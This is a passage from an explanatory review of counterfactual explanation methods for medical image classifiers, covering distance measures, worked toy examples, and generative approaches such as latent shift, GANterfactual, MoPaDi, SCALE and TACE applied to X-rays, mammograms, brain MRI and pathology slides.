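- L2 squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root, like the straight-line distance between two points on a map. Squaring makes large changes expensive. Under L2, one change of 1.0 costs the same as a hundred changes of 0.1, whereas under L1 the hundred small changes cost ten times as much.
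- SSIM (structural similarity) slides a small window over both images and compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark inside it. Identical images score 1, so software uses 1 minus SSIM as the distance.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a network trained on ordinary photographs and compares the network's internal responses, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look more alike.

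L1 and L2 compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same place, so both distances can be large if a mammogram moves one pixel to the left, though nobody would notice the shift. LPIPS is usually less sensitive to such shifts. However, it was built using people's judgements of patches of everyday photographs, and it may not be sensitive to the differences that matter to a radiologist, such as a few bright specks of calcium.

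### A mole with two nearest explanations

An invented example shows how much depends on the distance. Suppose a classifier uses only three measurements of a mole, each on a made-up scale, and computes

z = 1.0 · diameter + 2.0 · border irregularity + 0.5 · brightness − 1.5.

The classifier turns z into a score between 0 and 1 using 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so z = 0 gives a score of 0.5. The mole has a diameter of 1.0, a border irregularity of 1.0 and a brightness of 0.6. That gives z = 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 1.8 and a score of about 0.86, so the classifier labels the mole "malignant". To reach the threshold, z has to fall by 1.8.

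Under L2, the smallest change that makes the classifier call the mole benign alters each measurement in proportion to its weight. The changes are (−0.34, −0.69, −0.17), with a length of 0.79. The explanation would be that the classifier would have called the mole benign if it had been somewhat smaller, much smoother and slightly less bright. Under L1, the smallest change alters only the measurement with the largest weight. Border irregularity falls from 1.0 to 0.1, and the other measurements stay the same. The explanation is then that a nearly smooth border would have been enough by itself.

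Both explanations are correct, and each is the nearest under its own distance. The L1 change has the smaller L1 length (0.9 against 1.2), and the L2 change has the smaller L2 length (0.79 against 0.9). Both stop exactly at the threshold, so the change must be slightly larger to switch the label. A dermatologist who sees only the L1 version could easily conclude that the diameter played no part, although it contributed 1.0 to z. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference. A counterfactual shows that the decision depended on the features it changes, but it is no evidence that the other features were irrelevant. They suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which one can find by starting the search from several random points.

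The same mole illustrates the effect of the trade-off weight λ. To keep the arithmetic simple, the penalised sum here uses z instead of the score, with squared L2 as the distance and a target of z = −0.2. With λ = 1, the search ends at z = 0.12, where the score is 0.53 and the label is still "malignant". With λ = 10, it ends at z = −0.16 and the label changes. The edit then has a length of 0.86, slightly more than the 0.79 needed to change the label.

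Now suppose that the nearest real mole with a "benign" label has a diameter of 0.6, a border irregularity of 0.2 and a brightness of 0.8, so that z = −0.1. Its L2 distance from the query mole is 0.92, not much more than the edited mole's. But it is brighter than the query mole, so somebody comparing the two might conclude that brighter moles look benign to the classifier, when brightness actually raises the score.

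The smallest change also depends on how the features are scaled. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If diameter typically varies by 1.0 and the other two measurements by only 0.2, the smallest L1 change is no longer to the border but to the diameter, which falls by 1.8 to an impossible −0.8. Wachter and colleagues found similarly impossible values in real data, using a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam and race. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but their first search, which used plain squared L2, changed one student's race to 0.3. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the search gave another student an earlier grade average of −1.6. After they adjusted for the spread of each feature, that student's average fell only from 3.7 to 3.5, and most of the change was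 to the exam result.

Limiting each feature to the values it can take removes the worst of this. White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, change one feature at a time within its possible range and record the smallest change that reverses the decision. For the invented mole, the three single changes would be −1.8 in diameter, −0.9 in border irregularity and −3.6 in brightness. If none of these features can have a negative value, only the change in border irregularity is possible.

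In *Beyond Known Reality*, Tanyel, Ayvaz and Keserci (2023) did this kind of calculation on real tumours, using data from 112 children with four types of tumour at the back of the brain. They measured how bright each tumour and the normal tissue were on six kinds of MRI image. Then they searched for small changes in the tumour's values that would make a classifier name a different type, such as ependymoma instead of medulloblastoma. They kept the values for normal tissue fixed as a reference and generated five counterfactuals for each change of type. To check plausibility, they tested statistically whether the altered values resembled those of real children with the new type. They looked for the smallest change because it shows which measurements separate two types that are hard to tell apart. They admit that asking how to turn one tumour into another sounds nonsensical at first, since nobody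 can do it.

White and colleagues argue that even a correct counterfactual doesn't show the relative importance of the features or how they interact, which requires an equation like the one for z. They also point to outcomes with more than one sufficient cause, such as a window hit by two vandals' rocks at the same moment. Similarly, a mammogram might contain two masses, either of which would be enough for the label "malignant". Removing one wouldn't change the label, so a counterfactual image has to alter both, and a radiologist can't tell from it whether the label depended on the two masses together or either would have been enough.

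### Changes that nobody can see

With three measurements, any change big enough to reverse the decision is big enough to notice. Changing each of the mole's measurements by 0.03 moves z by at most 0.105. An image has so many pixels that changes too small to notice can add up and reverse the decision.

Take another invented classifier, which works directly on an image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 in all, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies every pixel by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results together with a constant. Suppose again that z = 1.8. Now darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by 0.03. Each pixel lowers z by only 0.00003, but together they lower it by

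65,536 × 0.001 × 0.03 ≈ 1.97,

so z becomes −0.17 and the label flips to "benign". A change of 0.03 is about eight of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital image. Scattered over the picture in what looks like random noise, it is practically invisible.

By the definition above, this is an excellent counterfactual, since it is valid and very close to the original. Turning a patch of 60 by 60 mid-grey pixels into a pattern of pure black and white would also lower z by 1.8, and anyone could see the change. But its L2 length is 30, against about 7.7 for the invisible change, so a search that minimises L2 will choose the invisible one. Using L1 instead hardly helps, because the lengths are similar, at 1,800 for the patch and 1,966 for the noise.

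Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples, and researchers who study the security of image classifiers produce them on purpose. Real networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but Wachter and colleagues report that large image classifiers are particularly vulnerable to such changes. An attack called DeepFool defines the smallest change that alters a label, and they call that change "a counterfactual by a different name". It is an accurate explanation, because the classifier does respond to that faint pattern, and a developer ought to know about it. But a radiologist who asked whether the score depended on the mass would see two mammograms that look identical.

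Wachter and colleagues suggest informally that these images fail because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual therefore has to come from a possible world as well as a close one, and they thought that more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for images. Later methods add a requirement of plausibility. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, write it as a constraint on the same minimisation:

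x′ ∈ P, where P is the set of all plausible images.

P is hard to define. The strictest definition allows only images that already exist, so the counterfactual is again the nearest unlike neighbour. A looser one allows any image in a region where the training data are dense. For images, most methods now rely on a network trained to generate realistic ones. Under any definition, the constraint removes candidates from the search, so the counterfactual can only become more distant or stay the same.

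### Closest or most plausible

Kuhl and colleagues used an online game to test whether people learn more from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones, and expected that they would. Players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves of each of five plants, without knowing which plants were good for them. Good choices made the pack grow and bad ones made it shrink. After every second round, players saw a choice that would have led to a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual and the other saw a plausible one, defined as a combination that occurred in the training data, so the experiment compared minimal edits with nearest real cases.

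The group with the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs by the last two of the twelve rounds, although the effect was small and the groups didn't differ significantly over the game as a whole. Both groups found the feedback about equally helpful. When the researchers asked which plants had mattered, the groups scored about the same, but only the players with plausible counterfactuals named the relevant plants more often than chance would predict. So the players with larger packs apparently couldn't say what they had learned. The analysis covers 74 of the 100 people recruited, because the rest failed checks the researchers had set in advance.

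Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausibility did not help people who knew nothing about aliens, since any diet seemed as likely as any other. The closest counterfactuals also differed less from what a player had just done, so there was less to take in. Neither explanation carries over easily to a radiologist, who knows what a breast can look like. The game also had no images, so it had no equivalent of a change too faint to see.

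Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread, told them the right answer and the network's answer, and gave them a pen and an eraser to correct each image. They then ran four computer methods on the same digits. The students made much larger changes than three of the four methods, under both L1 and L2. Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible change. Their edits were smaller than the other students', but still larger than those the methods produced.

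The students' digits also belonged more clearly to the right class, to which the network gave an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.62 for digits from the method that minimises distance alone. A pilot with five people and 30 doodles included a helicopter that the network had misclassified as a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while the methods changed a few pixels imperceptibly or, in the case of Revise, produced nothing.

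The data from Delaney and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble a prototype of the other class. Nobody in the study chose between two explanations or had to learn anything from one. Participants were told to "help the program" label the image correctly, which encourages them to draw an unmistakable 5 rather than one that barely passes. A person with a pen also can't make a faint change to hundreds of pixels at once, even if that would be the smallest edit. Studies by Forster and colleagues, which Delaney and colleagues summarise, give a more direct sign of preference. People in those studies rated the counterfactuals from a new method as more realistic, typical and suitable than those from the method of Wachter and colleagues.

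Numerical measures of plausibility also disagree with one another. One, IM1, uses two networks that compress and redraw images, one trained on the new class and one on the old. It divides the first network's error by the second's, so a low value means that the image belongs with the new class. The students' digits scored 0.98 and the minimal edits 1.01, although the two sets of images look very different. On another measure, based on how densely the training data surround an image, Revise did much better than the students. A method can therefore look plausible or implausible depending on which measure its inventors report.

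The most useful counterfactual for a tumour image depends largely on what the doctor wants to know. A student learning to recognise melanomas may be better off with something close to a prototype, as the results with avocados suggest. The radiologist who disagrees with the classifier's benign label already knows what a cancer looks like. She wants to know how much more ragged the margin would have to be for the classifier to label the mass malignant. Drawing a textbook cancer into her mammogram can't show her that, because a much smaller change would already have changed the label.

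## How generative models produce the alternative image

To get an edit that a radiologist can see and believe, most methods leave the drawing to a generative model, a network that has learned from many real images to produce realistic ones. The search then adjusts a code, a fairly short list of numbers that the model turns into a picture, instead of adjusting pixels. If z is the code and D(z) the picture, the sum that Wachter and colleagues minimise becomes

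λ · (f(D(z)) − y′)² + d(x, D(z)).

If a code of 512 numbers describes an image of 256 by 256 pixels, each number represents 128 pixels on average, so the code can hold little of the faint, scattered noise that can reverse a decision without visibly changing the image. A few methods do not use a generative model. Several of the designs below were first used on chest X-rays, and the methods for tumours reuse many of the same parts.

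### Shifting the code of an autoencoder

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder compresses an image into a code, and the decoder redraws the image from the code. Training adjusts both until the redrawn images resemble the originals. Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues used one for a very simple counterfactual method, which they described in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021). It takes an existing chest X-ray classifier and an autoencoder, and works like this:

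1. The encoder turns the query image x into a code, z = E(x).
2. The decoder redraws the image, the classifier scores it, and the software computes the gradient g, which records how fast the score would rise if each number in the code rose a little.
3. The software moves the code against the gradient, z_λ = z − λ · g, for a series of increasing values of λ, and decodes each new code into a picture.
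4. It plays the pictures as a short video.

Suppose a code has three numbers, (0.8, −0.3, 1.1), and the gradient is (0.5, 0, −0.2). Raising the first number raises the score, changing the second has no effect, and raising the third lowers the score. With λ = 1 the code becomes (0.3, −0.3, 1.3), and with λ = 2 it becomes (−0.2, −0.3, 1.5). The numbers need not correspond to anything a doctor could name, so only the decoded pictures show what has changed, such as a heart that shrinks from frame to frame as the score falls.

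The autoencoder is the weak point, because any detail its code doesn't capture is lost before the shift begins. A few specks of calcium on a mammogram could disappear in the redrawing, and a doctor who compared the last frame with the original might think that removing them had changed the classifier's decision. Comparing the last frame with the first, which is the redrawn original, avoids this mistake. The classifier may also score the redrawn image differently. If it gives the real mammogram 0.86 and the redrawn one 0.40, the video starts on the wrong side of the threshold and explains a decision that the classifier never made about this patient. The gradient is another problem, because it is accurate only near the starting point. A large λ can move the code into regions that weren't covered in the decoder's training, and the label isn't guaranteed to change on the way.

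*Explaining the black-box smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2023) tested a related method called xGEM, which also searches the code of an autoencoder. xGEM changed the classifier's decision for most chest X-rays, but the images it produced were poor, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The FID compares a network's internal responses to real and generated images, and a low value means the two sets look alike. xGEM's values were two to three times as high as those of the paper's own generator.

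### A network that draws the image for any score

That generator doesn't search at all when a new patient's image arrives. Singla and colleagues train it in advance to take two inputs, the query image x and a desired score c, and to return a version of the image that the classifier would score at about c:

x_c = G(E(x), c)

Here E is an encoder and G is the network that generates the image. Raising c from 0 to 1 in steps produces a series of X-rays of the same chest, from one that the classifier scores as clearly healthy to one that it scores as clearly diseased. The researchers trained a separate generator for each of three findings: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and fluid in the lungs. For each finding, they sorted X-rays into ten bins by the classifier's score, with 2,500 to 3,000 images per bin, so that each generator had examples at every score level. The classifier stays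 fixed throughout, but the method needs its gradients.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms, and each prevents a different failure.

The penalty term for realism comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN). Another network, the discriminator, receives real and generated X-rays and learns to tell them apart. The generator's penalty rises when the discriminator succeeds. As both networks improve, the generated X-rays become harder to distinguish from real ones. In this version, the discriminator also assesses whether an image fits the generator's target bin.

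The term for agreement with the classifier feeds the generated image into the classifier and compares the resulting score with the desired score c. Its main part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If c is 0.9, the divergence is 0.31 when the classifier returns 0.6 and 0.04 when it returns 0.8. Without this term, the generator could produce realistic X-rays that did not change the classifier's score.

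The preservation term keeps the image recognisable as the same patient. If c equals the image's current score, the generator should return the image unchanged. If the generator moves an image to another score and back, the result should match the original. Averaging the pixel error over the whole image would understate errors in small regions. If the heart covers 5,000 of the 65,536 pixels, and every heart pixel is off by 0.1 while the rest are perfect, the average error is only 0.008. Singla and colleagues therefore use a segmentation network to outline the heart and lungs, and average the error within each region, which gives 0.1 for the heart in this example. They also run an object detector on the original and generated images, and penalise the generator if a pacemaker or other hardware becomes harder to detect.

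An edit counted as successful if it moved the classifier's score by more than 0.8. The generator achieved this in 91% of X-rays for an enlarged heart, 97% for fluid around the lungs and 98% for fluid in the lungs. This test was stricter than a change of label, since moving an image from 0.9 to 0.2 would have counted as a failure. The edits also made medical sense. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart partly from the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's, and a ratio above 0.5 is abnormal. This ratio rose when the generator pushed healthy X-rays towards "enlarged" and fell when it did the reverse.

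The method did much worse at keeping devices. Only 52% of images with a pacemaker still had a detectable one after the edit. The figure was 40% with a plain pixel comparison, so comparing region by region helped, but not enough. The detector was only 80% accurate, so some of the pacemakers it missed may still have been there. In additional experiments, the pacemaker had very little effect on the classifier's score. A doctor who sees it vanish can't know that, and may reasonably conclude that it influenced the score or that the image shows a different patient. The same could happen with a surgical clip on a mammogram.

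The other limit is resolution. The generated X-rays have 256 by 256 pixels, far fewer than a standard X-ray, so a cluster of calcium specks or the spiky edge of a small mass would be hard to judge. If the images were larger, fewer would fit in the computer's memory at once. The researchers would then have to use fewer bins, and the series would jump instead of changing smoothly.

The target probability c can in principle be set just past the decision threshold, which would produce an image close to the nearest counterfactual. But Singla and colleagues tested their method with c at 0 or 1. An image made with c at 1 shows what the classifier scores as near-certain disease, which is a much larger change than the smallest one that would have altered the label.

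### Why the classifier has to be part of the training

A design called CycleGAN can produce images that look very much like counterfactuals without using the classifier. It translates images from one collection into the style of another and needs no matched pairs, which suits medicine because nobody has X-rays of the same patient on the same day with and without pneumonia. It trains two generators at once. G turns healthy X-rays into ones that look like pneumonia, and F does the opposite. Each has its own discriminator, and a further term, ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁, penalises any difference between an image x and the copy produced by applying G and then F.

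However, a plain CycleGAN explains the data and not the classifier. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, point out that its pictures would be counterfactuals if the classifier were always correct, but that they might still be bad explanations, because a classifier needn't use every feature that separates the two classes. For example, if the melanomas in a collection of mole photographs have ragged borders, uneven colour and often a ruler beside them, a CycleGAN that turns melanomas into harmless moles will smooth the border, even out the colour and remove the ruler. It will do so whether the classifier uses all of these features or only the ruler.

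Mertes and colleagues add the classifier's decision to the sum that the generators minimise. Write C(G(x)) for the pair of probabilities, healthy and pneumonia, that the classifier assigns to the translated image. The new term for generator G is

‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖²,

with (1, 0) as the target for F. If the classifier gives the translated image a 60% probability of pneumonia, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and at 90% it is 0.02. The penalty continues to fall after the label has changed, so training favours edits that go well beyond the threshold. The researchers wanted this, because they were making pictures for laypeople. They note that a target of (0.49, 0.51) would give images closer to the decision boundary.

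On 2,972 test X-rays, the new term raised the share of images that changed the classifier's prediction from 37.75% to 94.68%. Singla and colleagues also tested a CycleGAN, which changed the decision for only 43% to 57% of images by their stricter standard. Of the methods they compared, the CycleGAN produced the most realistic images, as measured by FID, but most often failed to change the decision.

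The GANterfactual generator was better at adding pneumonia (99.77%) than at removing it (87.19%). If the same holds for tumours, the generator would work better when a radiologist sees a mass that the classifier labels benign, because she needs an image with more signs of disease.

### Diffusion autoencoders on tumour slides

A diffusion model learns to remove noise by predicting the random amount of noise that software has added to a training image, so that it can be subtracted. Starting from pure noise and repeating the subtraction many times produces a new image. A diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder, which gives the denoising network a code for the original image. The code helps the network predict the noise only if it describes the image's content well, so training the two together makes the encoder produce useful codes. The decoded images are usually much sharper than those of an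 ordinary autoencoder. *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad, Schinz and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to both classification and regression, where the output is a value on a scale, such as a grade of severity.

For tumour slides there is MoPaDi, which Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. A slide is far too large to process at once, so the software cuts it into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. An encoder turns each tile into a code z of 512 numbers. By running the denoising process in reverse, the software also converts the tile into a pattern of noise, x_T, which retains fine detail that the code leaves out. It then shifts the code and decodes it together with the unchanged noise:

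ẑ = z + α · 512 · d

counterfactual tile = D(x_T, ẑ)

Moving along the direction d raises the classifier's score for the other class, and α sets the size of the edit. For a linear classifier, d is its list of weights, while for a nonlinear one it is the gradient of that score, as in Cohen's latent shift. Since the same noise goes in each time, the same tile and α give the same picture.

Most labels in pathology apply to a whole patient. For example, the patient's type of cancer is recorded, but nobody has marked which of the thousands of tiles show it. Žigutytė and colleagues therefore use multiple-instance learning, in which the classifier receives all the tiles together and learns how much weight to give each. MoPaDi then edits the five tiles that contributed most.

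The method was tested on five tasks. The simplest was telling healthy colon lining from tumour. Three others were telling apart two types of liver cancer, two of lung cancer and two of breast cancer. The fifth was detecting microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, in colorectal cancer. Values for the area under the curve (AUC) are given below, first for cross-validation and then for patients at other institutions.

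| Task | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on outside patients | Edited tiles given the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsatellite instability, colorectal | 0.73 | 0.67 | most |
| Hepatocellular or bile-duct cancer, liver | 0.96 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Adenocarcinoma or squamous cell cancer, lung | 0.91 | 0.77 | 98.8% |
| Lobular or ductal cancer, breast | 0.86 | 0.70 | about 97% |

The last column is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose the range of α by increasing it in preliminary runs until the majority of edited tiles had changed class, so a high rate at the upper end is partly built in. It is also no sign of a good classifier. The breast classifier did badly on outside patients, and MoPaDi could still reverse nearly all of its decisions. (Some of the drop on outside patients may be due to preparation, because all of the outside slides except the liver ones came from frozen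 tissue, while the training slides came from tissue in paraffin.)

For the colon, lung and microsatellite tasks, three pathologists, joined by a trainee for the colon, looked at series of images running from the original tile to the counterfactual and ticked the features they saw at each end on a prepared list. When MoPaDi turned tumour into healthy colon lining, the dark, irregular nuclei and disorganised growth disappeared, and cells resembling the mucus-producing cells of a normal colon appeared. Edits towards microsatellite instability replaced glands with solid sheets of cells and added mucus, which fits what pathologists know about these tumours. Edits from squamous lung cancer to adenocarcinoma added glands and reduced keratin. Some of those tiles kept squamous features that would be odd in a real adenocarcinoma, although the classifier now labelled them adenocarcinoma. The researchers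 suggest that the classifier may rely more on other features.

For the liver and breast, two raters described what they saw in 16 examples per task. All eight edits from ductal to lobular breast cancer showed tumour cells lying singly, as lobular cancer cells tend to, and seven of the eight lacked glands. Both raters saw darker nuclei in five of the eight edits from lobular to ductal. Some of the tiles that contributed most to a "lobular" decision contained only muscle with a few stray tumour cells, so there was hardly anything to assess.

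These reports are encouraging, but in the published percentages for the checklist tasks, a feature counts as present if at least one rater ticked it, which is generous. The checklist contained the features that pathologists already associate with each class, so it had no box for an unexpected change, such as one in the texture of the background.

In the other assessment, the three pathologists and the trainee each classified 300 tiles, half of them real, as real or synthetic. They mistook 41.7% of the synthetic tiles for real ones. All four recognised real tiles more reliably than synthetic ones, so overall they did better than guessing.

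Many edits also changed the colour of the tissue. Hospitals stain slides slightly differently, so if patients with one diagnosis came mainly from certain hospitals, the classifier could use colour as a shortcut. To measure the effect of colour, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each microsatellite pair, one with the original tissue structure and the counterfactual's colours, the other with the counterfactual's structure and the original colours. They ran the classifier on all four versions and divided the total change in its raw score between colour and structure, splitting any joint effect equally. For edits towards instability, the median change was 8.9, and the median contributions were 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from colour (medians need not add up). Structure had the larger share in every patient. This check is useful and needs no pathologist, but the separation is only approximate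 because software that transfers a stain may also alter structure.

Cohen's latent shift computes the gradient through the decoder and then through a classifier that takes ordinary pixels, so it can explain a classifier that somebody else built. The classifiers that MoPaDi explains must take codes from its own encoder, so a hospital would have to adapt the procedure to explain a commercial product. Žigutytė and colleagues also ran the edited colorectal tiles through three independent classifiers built on other encoders, and the scores again moved in the intended direction. This suggests that the changes are relevant to microsatellite instability in general, but it doesn't establish that counterfactuals generated using those classifiers would have been the same.

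### From a tile to the whole slide

MoPaDi's success rates are based on what the classifier would predict from the edited tile alone. The actual decision depends on thousands of tiles, so altering five may not be enough to change it. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) edits as many tiles as needed to change the decision.

SCALE uses a sparse autoencoder, trained on 141.1 million tiles from 32 kinds of cancer, to build a catalogue of tissue patterns. The autoencoder rewrites each tile's code of 1,536 numbers as a list of 12,288 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list tends to respond to one recurring pattern, such as striated muscle or cells full of bubbles. For a given decision, SCALE finds a pattern associated with the other class, shifts the tile's code towards typical examples of it, and uses a diffusion model to draw the new tile. It starts with the tiles to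 which the classifier assigned the most attention, blends each edited tile into its surroundings, and returns the edited tissue to the classifier.

Qin and colleagues tested nine such changes on 134 slides, and the share of tiles they had to edit varied widely. When they turned normal colon into tumour, the classifier's probability came close to 1 after they had edited about 6% of the tiles, while the kidney classifier reached that level at about 25%. In prostate cancer, editing 1% of the tiles was enough to move the classifier from Gleason pattern 4 to pattern 5 with a probability above 0.9. When they changed head-and-neck tumours from HPV-negative to HPV-positive (HPV is a virus that causes some of these cancers), the probability crossed 0.5 only after they had edited half of the tiles, and editing every tile raised it to only about 0.7.

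No single tile can provide this information. A pathologist can diagnose cancer from a small patch, and a classifier that needs a quarter of the slide to look cancerous before it is confident could miss small tumours. But weak edits could produce the same result, and the percentages don't show which explanation is right.

In a blinded review, six pathologists rated SCALE's tissue more plausible than that of other methods in 91.7% of comparisons and found 96.7% of its images consistent with the intended diagnosis. Plausible edits can still be larger than necessary. In one colon example, steering the edited tiles at 40% strength raised the tumour probability from 0.021 to 0.999. Increasing the strength to 100% nearly tripled the presence of the tumour pattern but barely changed the classifier's output, so most of the added change was unnecessary for the new label. Because steering moves the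 tiles towards typical examples of the other class, the full-strength result resembles a prototype of that class more than the nearest counterfactual.

### Edits confined to the tumour

The difficulty with slides is that the evidence is spread out. In brain scans and mammograms the tumour is usually in one place, but generators also change the rest of the organ. Rossi, Lopez and Comminiello (2024), in *TACE*, compared two existing methods that have this problem. StylEx, which trains a GAN together with the classifier, often altered the shape or orientation of the organ. OCTET, which was designed for street scenes in self-driving car research, added internal structures to brains and drew tumours that filled nearly the whole breast.

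TACE modifies OCTET, and both describe an image by a set of blobs. Each blob is a region with numbers for its position and shape and others for its appearance, and a GAN turns the whole set into a picture. In a street scene a blob may correspond to a car. Rossi and colleagues use 20 blobs per medical image and proceed roughly as follows:

1. An encoder makes a first guess at the blobs for the query image.
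2. The software adjusts them until the generator redraws the image as accurately as possible. It compares the pixels, the perceptual distance (LPIPS) and the classifier's internal responses, and it keeps the blobs close to the first guess.
3. While it optimises the blobs to produce a counterfactual, it records how far each one moves, and selects the blob that changes most, k* = argmax ‖Δφ_k‖, where φ_k stands for the numbers that describe blob k's position and shape.
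4. It then lets only this blob and the blobs that overlap it change, and leaves the rest of the organ as it was.

The formulas in the paper cover the redrawing and the restriction but contain no term for changing the label. The method for changing it presumably comes from OCTET, since the label changes in most cases.

The researchers trained one classifier to distinguish brain slices with a meningioma from normal ones, and another to distinguish mammograms with cancer from those without. The classifiers were right 88% and 87% of the time, respectively. The table shows how often each method changed the classifier's decision and how much its images differed from the originals, as measured by LPIPS (lower means more similar).

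| Method | Brain MRI: decision changed | Brain MRI: LPIPS | Mammograms: decision changed | Mammograms: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StylEx | 42.67% | 0.33 | 74.67% | 0.74 |
| OCTET | 94.66% | 0.26 | 99.33% | 0.33 |
| TACE | 84.49% | 0.13 | 82.65% | 0.20 |

According to the paper's abstract, TACE raised success rates by 98.02% for brain tumours and 10.69% for breast cancer. These are relative gains over StylEx, the weakest of the three methods, and amount to about 42 and 8 percentage points. Compared with OCTET, the more similar method, TACE's success rate is 10 points lower on brain scans and nearly 17 points lower on mammograms. However, its images are much closer to the originals, with half of OCTET's LPIPS distance on brain scans. The researchers describe this exchange of validity for proximity as "a slight trade-off", which is optimistic given that 17 in 100 mammograms are left without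 a valid counterfactual.

The restriction makes the images closer even though no constraint can bring the nearest counterfactual any nearer, so OCTET was evidently often finding images well beyond the nearest. The averages may also cover somewhat different cases, if TACE's failures were images that would have needed a large change.

Some of the failures probably follow from the design. TACE can alter only one blob and its immediate neighbours, so it can't produce a valid image for a mammogram with two masses that lie far apart and are each enough for a classification of "cancer". Despite the name "tumour-aware", the method also doesn't ensure that the edit falls on the tumour, because the software selects the blob that moves most and has no outline of the tumour to check it against. If the classifier relied on a bright label in the corner of the film, the software might select the blob that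 covers it. That would correctly explain the decision, but it means that the location of the edit doesn't prove the classifier was using the tumour.

Speed is less of an obstacle than it used to be. TACE and OCTET each generated 250 counterfactuals in 2.5 hours on one graphics card, or 36 seconds per image, while StylEx took more than seven minutes per image. People at a consensus meeting on a disputed mammogram could wait 36 seconds for an image.

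### Instructions in words, and a GAN for brain tumours

Some newer generators let the user choose the change. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) describes InstructX2X, a generator for chest X-rays. The user supplies an X-ray and a written instruction, for example to add a small amount of fluid around the right lung, and a diffusion model makes the edit. The model learned from 19,204 examples, each with an earlier and a later X-ray of the same patient and an instruction describing what had changed between them.

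To keep the edit local, the software adds noise to the image and has the model predict that noise twice, with and without the instruction. The two predictions differ where the instruction would change the image. The software multiplies this map of differences by a mask of the places where radiologists have marked the finding in other patients, and blocks changes wherever the product is below a threshold. It also shows the user the map as an explanation of the edit. Radiologists have marked only eight findings, and for any other finding the mask covers the whole image.

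Min and colleagues checked whether editing changed the patient's apparent age or race, using networks that estimate both from X-rays. If an edit adds disease and also makes the patient look 20 years older, it can't show which change affected a classifier's score. Ages estimated from InstructX2X's images had a correlation of 0.83 with the patients' real ages, compared with 0.89 for unedited X-rays and 0.64 for the best competing method. Restricting edits to a region contributed little to this, since the correlation was already 0.82 without the restriction. Training on pairs from the same patient is a more likely reason. The restriction did bring the distribution of findings in the edited X-rays much closer to that in real ones.

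InstructX2X edits an image without guidance from a classifier, so the result is not a counterfactual explanation until someone runs the classifier on it and checks whether the label changes. *CPathOGen* (Rai, 2026) does this with tissue slides. Its generator changes the arrangement, form or appearance of the tissue as requested, and after verifying the change, Rai measures how models that predict breast cancer subtype or survival respond. Editing first would let the radiologist with the disputed mass choose which feature to test. She could ask for a more ragged margin and nothing else, then see whether the score changed, whereas an automatic search could alter some other feature instead. However, she would learn only about features she thought to ask about, and few people would think to ask about a shortcut.

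CX-GAN, the GAN that Murtaza tested on brain tumours, removes the tumour from an image and produces a map of what it removed. It is based on CycleGAN and has two generators. One turns a slice with a tumour into a normal-looking one, and the other produces a change map that should restore the original when added to the normal-looking slice. An earlier GAN method produced only the map and could match a patient's slice to any normal brain, so ordinary differences in anatomy showed up as disease. Requiring the map to restore the patient's own slice is meant to prevent this. For training and testing on brains, Murtaza used 3,174 slices with abnormalities and 463 without, from the public BraTS collection.

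CX-GAN minimises a loss with two terms for realism and one for recovering the original image after translating it back. None of these terms involves a classifier's decision, although Murtaza presents the method as a way to explain a model's decisions. The change map therefore shows how BraTS slices with tumours differ from those without, and it would be the same whatever classifier a hospital used. It could still help someone find a tumour. GANterfactual had dealt with this problem four years earlier by including a classifier term in its loss. It also starts from a CycleGAN, so that term could probably be added to CX-GAN without much difficulty.

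## Whether the image shows the classifier or the generator

Even when the classifier is used in the search, a second trained network, the generator, produces the image, and a doctor can't tell which network a change comes from. Suppose the radiologist reviewing the disputed mass receives an altered mammogram that the classifier now labels "malignant". The margin of the mass is more ragged, a surgical clip has vanished, and a patch of tissue far from the mass is slightly brighter. The margin may have changed because the classifier's score depends on it. The clip may have vanished because the generator was trained on few images with clips and can't reproduce them. The bright patch may be left over from the search, which stopped at the first image that changed the label.

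In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) name these three sources and argue that they are hard to separate in a finished image. The problem also affects edits that sound simple. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) warns that changing a patient's recorded sex in a generated image may also change correlated anatomy, traces of the scanner or shortcuts.

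### Realistic but unfaithful, and the reverse

A counterfactual image is faithful if the change it shows reflects what the classifier uses, and plausible if it could have come from a real patient. An image can have either property without the other. For example, a classifier might raise its score whenever a certain white letter appears in the corner of the film. A mammogram with the letter crudely pasted in would be implausible but faithful. If the letter appeared mostly alongside cancers in the generator's training images, the generator might add a convincing cancer along with the letter. Most readers would then think the cancer had changed the label, when the letter had.

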